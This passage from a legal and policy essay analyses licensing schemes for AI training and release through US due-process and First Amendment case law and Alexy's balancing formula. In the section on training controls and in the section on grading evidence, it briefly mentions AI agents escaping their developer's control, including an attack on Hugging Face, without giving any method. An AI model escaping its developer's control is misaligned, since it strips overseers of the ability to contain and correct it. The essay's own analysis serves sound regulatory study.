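The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government takes away someone's liberty or property, so a developer who wants a hearing about a licence must show that its liberty or property is at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to rehire a lecturer after his one-year contract ended, and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job because he had only hoped for another year. A property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which usually comes from a statute or a contract.

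An applicant's claim to a licence therefore depends heavily on how the law describes the officials' choice. If it says that they *may* license a run when they think it is in the public interest, an applicant can only hope for a licence. An applicant who meets five listed conditions has a much stronger claim if the law says that officials *must* license any developer who meets them, although the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants can have an entitlement at all. The uncomfortable result is that the Constitution may require less procedure from officials when a law gives them more discretion.

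People who already hold a licence are better protected. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a child had cycled into a clergyman's car, and Georgia planned to suspend his driving licence without considering whether he was at fault. He needed the car to visit his congregations, and the Court held that the state owed him a hearing before suspending the licence. A developer with a two-year licence would have a similar claim if officials tried to revoke it.

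A developer whose run needed no licence may be well protected too. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company owned the projects under state law, so the government had to let it see the unclassified evidence and respond. By analogy, a company that officials stop partway through a lawful run could point to its chips, contracts and half-trained model as its property. Companies could therefore have stronger procedural rights when officials stop a run than when they refuse to allow one.

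A company can also have a right to a hearing if the government damages its reputation and takes away a legal benefit at the same time. Lin applied this rule to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled an adversary and shut out of federal work. She then weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the government's need to act without a hearing. In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, for example to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money. But Lin did not think that what future Claude models might contain created an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install them. A training run that has not started would seldom be an emergency either, if the law already forbids the developer to start it without a licence.

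### The *Freedman* requirements

If a court treats a licence as a restriction on speech, the First Amendment may require stricter procedures. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start a lawsuit himself, with no assurance of a quick answer. It set three requirements for such schemes:

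- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it.
- Before a judge rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court mentioned a New York procedure for obscene books as a possible template. Under that procedure, a judge held a hearing within a day and ruled within two days after it ended. A judge would need longer to understand a dispute about a model's safeguards, but a licensing law could easily follow the same principle. The licensing office could have 30 days to examine a model, and would then have to either approve the release or ask a judge to block it.

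In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks without applying the *Freedman* requirements, because the rule had nothing to do with what people would say. It still required clear standards for officials and effective review by a court. *Thomas* would probably cover a training licence that depended on security and the isolation of agents, while *Freedman* might well cover a release licence that depended on a model's answers. The export controls on Fable 5 would have failed the *Freedman* test, since they had no deadline and Commerce never had to prove anything to a judge. The Legion case might have settled whether the test applied to them.

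### Safeguards and what each prevents

The Constitution may demand little, so a licensing statute should supply its own safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a statute could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set by statute | Officials invent a new requirement for a company they dislike | List the grounds for refusal, such as weak security, and rule out all others |
| Published reasons | Officials hide a factual mistake or treat similar companies differently | Publish a summary, and give the company and the court everything except details that would help attackers |
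| Deadlines | Officials use delay as a punishment or a bargaining tool | Make the office decide by a fixed day or go to court |
| Independent review | Officials judge their own mistakes | Let a judge, with technical experts, rerun the tests and overrule the office |
| Protection of trade secrets | A rival or a foreign spy obtains a developer's methods through the office | Inspect on the developer's premises, copy as little as possible and punish leaks |
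| Expiry dates | An emergency order lasts for years because nobody looks at it again | End each order automatically unless officials make a new finding |
| Ban on conditions about lawful content | The government uses the licence to control opinions | Forbid officials to consider the lawful views in a model's answers, training data or guiding principles |

Some of these limits conflict with quick action, so the law also needs an emergency procedure. Officials could stop a release immediately, but they would have to give the company their reasons within two days and defend the order before a judge within a week. The order would lapse after two weeks unless the judge extended it. Under this procedure, Commerce could still have sent its letter on 12 June. But an independent judge would have compared Fable 5 with the other models by 19 June, and unless Commerce had a good answer, the order would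 have ended by 26 June. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act work similarly but last longer.

These safeguards won't work if officials can get a company to delay or limit a model just by phoning it. A statute should require officials to put every such request in writing and to publish it within a few months, even if the company agreed to it.

The table mostly protects developers from officials. Pettit's argument also requires protecting the public from an office that is too friendly with the industry. Friedman's licensing boards, staffed by the trades they licensed, show this risk. The office should therefore publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and someone outside the industry, perhaps a state attorney general, should be able to challenge an approval in court.

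### If the controls had applied to training

Everything the government did to Anthropic and OpenAI between June and July affected the release of, or access to, models that already existed, so Anthropic could test the claim about Fable 5 and publish its results. If officials had refused permission to train Fable 5, neither the company nor a judge could have run a test to prove them wrong. This is another reason to limit the grounds for refusal to facts that a judge can check, such as the developer's security.

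A refusal to permit training would also attract less attention than the withdrawal of a model already in use. Customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days later, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) questioned it in a House letter of 18 June, and a customer sued on 23 June. An untrained model has no customers to complain. The developer might be the only outsider who knew about the refusal, and its next application would go to the same officials. Publishing the reasons for a refusal would therefore matter more for training than for release.

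The security case would usually be weaker, since the public can't misuse a model that is still in training. It would be strong if AI agents had begun to escape from a run, or if thieves were about to copy the weights. Those are reasons to stop a particular run, and the emergency procedure would cover them. A pause need not destroy any work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, but the company's chips would stand idle.

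Export law fits training even less well than it fits access, because a company that trains a model at home and keeps it there sends nothing abroad. But American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export, and Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A similar letter about an unfinished model could immediately take many of its researchers off the project, and the government would have interrupted a training run without a law that mentions training.

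## Weigh liberty against safety in three schemes

A licensing scheme can have a good aim, honest officials and no adequate substitute, and still restrict freedom more than its safety benefit justifies. Courts that use proportionality consider this last. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, calls this stage balancing and puts it after the tests of aim, suitability and necessity. At this stage, a court decides whether the rule disproportionately burdens the person whose right it restricts.

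Balancing matters for training rules because the necessity test excludes a licence only if a milder rule would work equally well. A register will seldom protect people quite as well as a licence, because an office that must approve every run will catch some that it would otherwise have missed. A licence that adds very little safety and imposes an enormous burden can therefore pass the necessity test, and only balancing can rule it out.

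### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the best-known account of balancing. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He would judge how important safety is in a particular case by how badly it would suffer without the measure. He then grades the actual interference with liberty and the hypothetical interference with safety as light, moderate or serious.

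One of his examples is the German rule that tobacco companies must print health warnings on their products. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this a light interference with the companies' freedom to pursue their business, while a ban on tobacco would have been a serious one. Because smoking is a serious danger to health, the Court found the rule obviously justified.

Two more judgements complete the calculation. Some principles are more important than others whatever the case, as the right to life is more important than a general freedom to do as one likes. And evidence can be weak or strong. Alexy's second law requires more certain evidence for heavier interferences. With L for liberty and S for safety, his formula is

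W = (intensity_L × importance_L × reliability_L) ÷ (intensity_S × importance_S × reliability_S)

Intensity and importance are each 1, 2 or 4. Reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible, and 1/4 if it is speculative ("not evidently false", in Alexy's words). If W is above 1, liberty prevails and the measure is unjustified. If W is below 1, safety prevails. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the legislature may decide either way.

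Alexy uses the formula to reconstruct a case about cannabis. The Court upheld a criminal ban although the evidence that the ban was necessary was only plausible. If the two principles were equally important and the danger to public health was serious, the interference with liberty can have been moderate at most:

(2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1

If the interference had been serious, the result would have been 2 and the ban would have been unconstitutional. On the same assumptions, plausible evidence of a serious danger could support a training licence if waiting for permission is a moderate interference, but it could not support a total ban.

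Alexy gets the grade "moderate" by working backwards from the verdict. Someone facing prison for having cannabis would probably call the interference serious. The calculation shows exactly where that person and the Court disagree but can't show who is right.

### Notice, permission and a growth limit

The first scheme requires notice of a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the second requires permission before such a run, and the third legally limits how fast developers may increase their training inputs, such as compute. Notice is a light intrusion on liberty (1). Permission is a moderate one (2), provided that officials decide quickly and by fixed criteria. The growth limit is serious (4), because developers can't earn the right to exceed it by taking precautions. All three intrusions are certain, so reliability on the liberty side is 1.

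The liberty interest is weak (1) for an ordinary commercial run. It is strong (4) if, for example, officials judge models by their opinions. The aim is to prevent mass deaths, so its importance is 4. Suppose, to begin with, that each stricter scheme prevents correspondingly more harm, so that the safety gains are also 1, 2 and 4. For permission, with a weak interest and plausible evidence, the result is

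(2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 4 × 1/2) = 1/2

| Scheme | Weak interest, speculative evidence | Weak, plausible | Weak, certain | Strong interest, speculative evidence | Strong, plausible | Strong, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Permission | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Growth limit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The three rows are identical because the intrusion and the safety gain cancel out. If a licence intrudes twice as much as a register and prevents twice as much harm, the formula gives no reason to prefer the register. A milder rule is easier to justify only if it would work equally well, in which case the necessity test has already excluded the licence, or if safety gains increase proportionally less than intrusion.

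A strong liberty interest multiplies every result by four, so the evidence has to be four times as reliable to bring the result back down. Speculative evidence is enough for a stalemate when the liberty interest is weak, but when it is strong, the government needs certain evidence to reach a stalemate and, on these assumptions, can never do better. Alexy's measure of importance therefore has the same effect as the multiplier k in the comparison of benefits and costs.

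Now suppose that the stricter schemes are only slightly safer than notice, so that all three gains count as moderate.

| Scheme | Weak interest, speculative evidence | Weak, plausible | Weak, certain | Strong interest, speculative evidence | Strong, plausible | Strong, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Permission | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Growth limit | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

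The result now doubles with each step to a stricter scheme. The notice requirement passes whenever the liberty interest is weak, and even when that interest is strong, plausible evidence is enough for a tie. The growth limit fails whenever the evidence is speculative or the liberty interest is strong.

Both tables compare each scheme with having no rule, which can make a licence look better than it is. Suppose a register prevents 40 units of harm and imposes 5 units of intrusion, while a licence prevents 50 and imposes 45. Each does more good than harm. But moving from the register to the licence would add 40 units of intrusion to prevent 10 more units of harm. The necessity test would not rule out the licence, because the register is not equally effective. Anyone choosing between the two should therefore weigh the extra intrusion against the extra safety.

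### Which grade the evidence deserves

In the cannabis case, the reliability figure measured the evidence that a ban was necessary to avoid the danger, not just the evidence that cannabis was dangerous. Reliability should be judged the same way for AI rules. The attack on Hugging Face makes it certain that agents can escape their developer's control, but at most plausible that officials notified of a run, or an inspection before licensing, would have found the flaw in time.

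The evidence for a growth limit is even weaker. The limit's benefit depends on whether defenders and safety researchers would use the extra time well and whether developers elsewhere would catch up. If that evidence is speculative and the liberty interest is weak, the growth limit gets 1 in the first table and 2 in the second. Its supporters would then need to show that it prevents far more harm than a licence does, which is difficult because nobody has observed the effects of such a limit.

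*Una vez más* argues that the laws of balancing only limit a decision-maker's discretion and do not rank the options, and that Alexy's formula therefore misstates them. If that is correct, a register's lower result of 1/4 does not make it better than a licence at 1/2. The legislature may adopt either, and needs some other reason to choose between them.

The choice of numbers matters too. Alexy says the numbers only illustrate judgements, and he chose a doubling scale because he thinks rights resist interference increasingly strongly the more severe it is. He also describes a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256. A life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street would get 256 on that scale, but only 8 if one numbered the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracted.

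In close cases the scale can decide the outcome. Take a university that needs a licence, with a moderate liberty interest, a moderate safety gain and plausible evidence. The result is

(2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (2 × 4 × 1/2) = 1

Number the grades 1, 2 and 3 instead, and it becomes

(2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (2 × 3 × 1/2) = 4/3

The licence is now unjustified, although nobody's view of the university, the danger or the evidence has changed. A result near 1 should therefore carry little weight.

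### Delay and the advantage to incumbents

The formula weighs one liberty against one aim, so it is easy to overlook people who are neither developers nor victims of an attack. Suppose each year's new model gives its users $12 billion a year more in value than the last one. If licensing delays every model by three months, but developers work on the next one in the meantime, users spend three months of each year with an older model and lose $3 billion a year.

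The loss is much greater if developers can't start the next model until the last one is licensed. Each cycle then takes 15 months instead of 12. After five years, developers have finished four models instead of five, and users are losing $12 billion a year and rising. A growth limit is meant to slow progress in this way, so its supporters should count the whole loss as a cost of the limit.

Delay may also cost patients' lives, so the right to life can be at stake on both sides. Alexy notes that the formula has to be extended when more than two principles collide, and the simplest extension is to add another term to the top. Take permission with a weak interest and plausible evidence, which had a result of 1/2. Grade the harm to patients as light, its importance as 4 and the evidence as plausible:

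(2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 4 × 1/2) ÷ (2 × 4 × 1/2) = 4 ÷ 4 = 1

Counting the patients changes the result from a fairly comfortable pass to a stalemate. But the evidence about them has to meet the same standard as the evidence about attacks. If a company says only that its next model might cure something, that benefit is speculative.

Licensing can also protect the companies that are already ahead, since its fixed costs weigh more on smaller developers. If customers spend $50 billion a year on leading models and weaker competition raises prices by 4 per cent, they pay an extra $2 billion. Most of that goes to the companies' owners, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out across society, but customers still have a good reason to object.

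A growth limit could favour the leaders even more, depending on how legislators write it. Suppose every company may at most double its largest run each year, and the leader starts at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a challenger at 10²⁶. After three years, the leader can train at 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the challenger has only reached 8 × 10²⁶, where the leader began. The limit has kept the gap at eight to one. A common ceiling would let the challenger catch up but would restrict the leader more.

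### Whether liberty and safety share a scale

Liberty and safety have no common unit, and many critics think this makes balancing them a pretence. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that weighing "takes place either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), criticized the assumption that "conflicts of values can be reduced to issues of intensity or degree". If he is right, the tables above make something that nobody has measured look precise.

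Alexy replies that people can compare how important things are to a constitution even if they can't compare the things themselves. He relies on a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court treated as a serious interference with free expression. The first insult came in a series of joke names and did the officer moderate harm at most, so the Court found damages for it disproportionate. The second humiliated him, and the Court let those damages stand. The judges had no common measure for dignity and satire, but they gave reasons that others could examine and dispute.

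A scale must also be independent of the person using it. *On Apples and Oranges* discusses the legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff's demand for a scale "external to the Justices’ personal preferences" and endorses Alexy's answer, which appeals to the constitution. This answer suits a judge better than a legislator designing a new scheme, because the constitution may leave the legislator free to choose. She could instead ask how much delay her country already imposes on builders, drug companies and reactor operators to prevent a death, and explain why she treats AI differently if she does.

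Grégoire Webber's objection goes further. Möller quotes him as saying that "reason cannot determine the choice" between two schemes when each is better in some respect. A register and a licence are such a pair, since a register preserves more liberty and a licence may provide more safety. But his claim is too broad. Almost anyone can see, without converting days into deaths, that a licence that delays every run by a year to prevent the theft of one laptop is disproportionate, and that one that delays every run by a day to prevent a thousand deaths is not. So the difference between liberty and safety makes close cases hard, but it doesn't make comparison impossible in general.

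In close cases, a result of exactly 1 can mislead. If a 30-day wait and its safety benefit were equal, cutting the wait to 29 days would settle the matter in favour of the licence, but in practice such a small change usually doesn't settle it. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options "on a par" when people can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equal. That describes most stalemates over AI rules better than a tie does.

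Developers may not want the critics to win this argument. Möller uses Jeremy Waldron's idea of strong incommensurability, where neither of two values outweighs the other and they are not equal. If liberty and safety were incommensurable in this sense, no choice between them could be a mistake, so a court would have no ground for overturning the legislature's choice. Both a licence and a decision to leave training unregulated would be safe from challenge at the balancing stage.

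Möller thinks that balancing need not mean measuring. His example is *Hatton v. United Kingdom*, in which people living near Heathrow complained about night flights. The European Court of Human Rights first decided for the residents, and its Grand Chamber then decided for the government. Möller argues that the case would have been extremely easy if the judges had only been adding up money, because the flights were worth so much and the residents were few. The judges were asking how much noise a state may impose on people for an economic benefit. Similarly, one can ask how much danger a company may impose on strangers to sell a better model, and how long a government may make the company wait to reduce that danger.

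This reply saves balancing but makes it less distinctive. In *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, Möller explains that balancing privacy against security means arguing morally about how much of each to protect. Webber also wants open moral and political argument, but he thinks talk of weights gets in its way. He argues in *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* that proportionality conceals more than it reveals. He is right about anyone who presents a number without further argument. The formula is still useful as a list of six judgements, because anyone who dislikes the result has to say which judgement is wrong.

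### Whether basic liberties can be traded at all

Someone can accept that liberty and safety are comparable and still refuse to trade one for the other. Möller imagines a state killing one person to save five others with his organs. The lives are comparable, and five is more than one, but killing him would still be wrong. Dworkin and Rawls similarly protect certain liberties against trade-offs.

The objection applies to few training rules, because an ordinary commercial run is not an exercise of a basic liberty. When a rule does limit a basic liberty, Rawls's exception for protecting other basic liberties could still permit it. The state would have to show that the limit protected people from violence and left the liberty's central range intact.

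Proportionality can also exclude some reasons before the weighing starts. In *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom*, which concerned a ban on gay people in the armed forces, the European Court of Human Rights did not consider disapproval of homosexuality as a possible justification. Judges could likewise give no weight to a government's wish to avoid embarrassment by a chatbot. They have to exclude such aims at the first stage because the lowest score on Alexy's scale is 1. An improper aim that reached the formula would be treated as having some importance, and a useless rule as having some safety gain.

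The formula has no zero for liberty either, so it gives some weight to any freedom that someone claims, including a company's freedom to run agents with no isolation. Tsakyrakis later criticised proportionality for assuming a "total freedom" to do everything one wants, as the legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis explains. Anyone who thinks nobody has a claim to expose strangers to the danger of such a run should reject the calculation for it, rather than enter a low number.

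### Mistakes to look for

A reviewer who receives a completed calculation can check for these errors:

- The government counts one benefit twice, for instance as lives saved and again as national security, when both refer to the same attack. If two equal entries describe one benefit, W is half what it should be.
- It treats a speculative harm as certain. With a strong liberty interest and gains that match the intrusion, this reduces W from 4 to 1 and turns a clear failure into a stalemate.
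- It proves that AI is dangerous and assumes that its rule would help. The reliability figure should reflect the weaker of the two claims.
- An opponent discounts the same doubt twice. If someone has already graded the safety gain as light because an attack is improbable, the low probability is not a reason to call the evidence speculative as well. Investigators can have excellent evidence that a risk is small.
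- The government credits the scheme with precautions that developers already take, or that another law already requires. Only the additional protection counts.
- It grades the burden by its effect on a rich company when the rule also covers universities. An average can hide a strong objection from a small group, so each group needs its own calculation.
- A company presents lost profits, lost wages and lost investment as separate harms when they are partly the same money, or treats a hoped-for medical discovery as certain.
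- Someone has adjusted the grades after seeing the answer. A reviewer can ask for the reasons behind each grade in writing, then change one grade at a time. If a single step reverses the verdict, the dispute is about that grade, and more evidence should go there.
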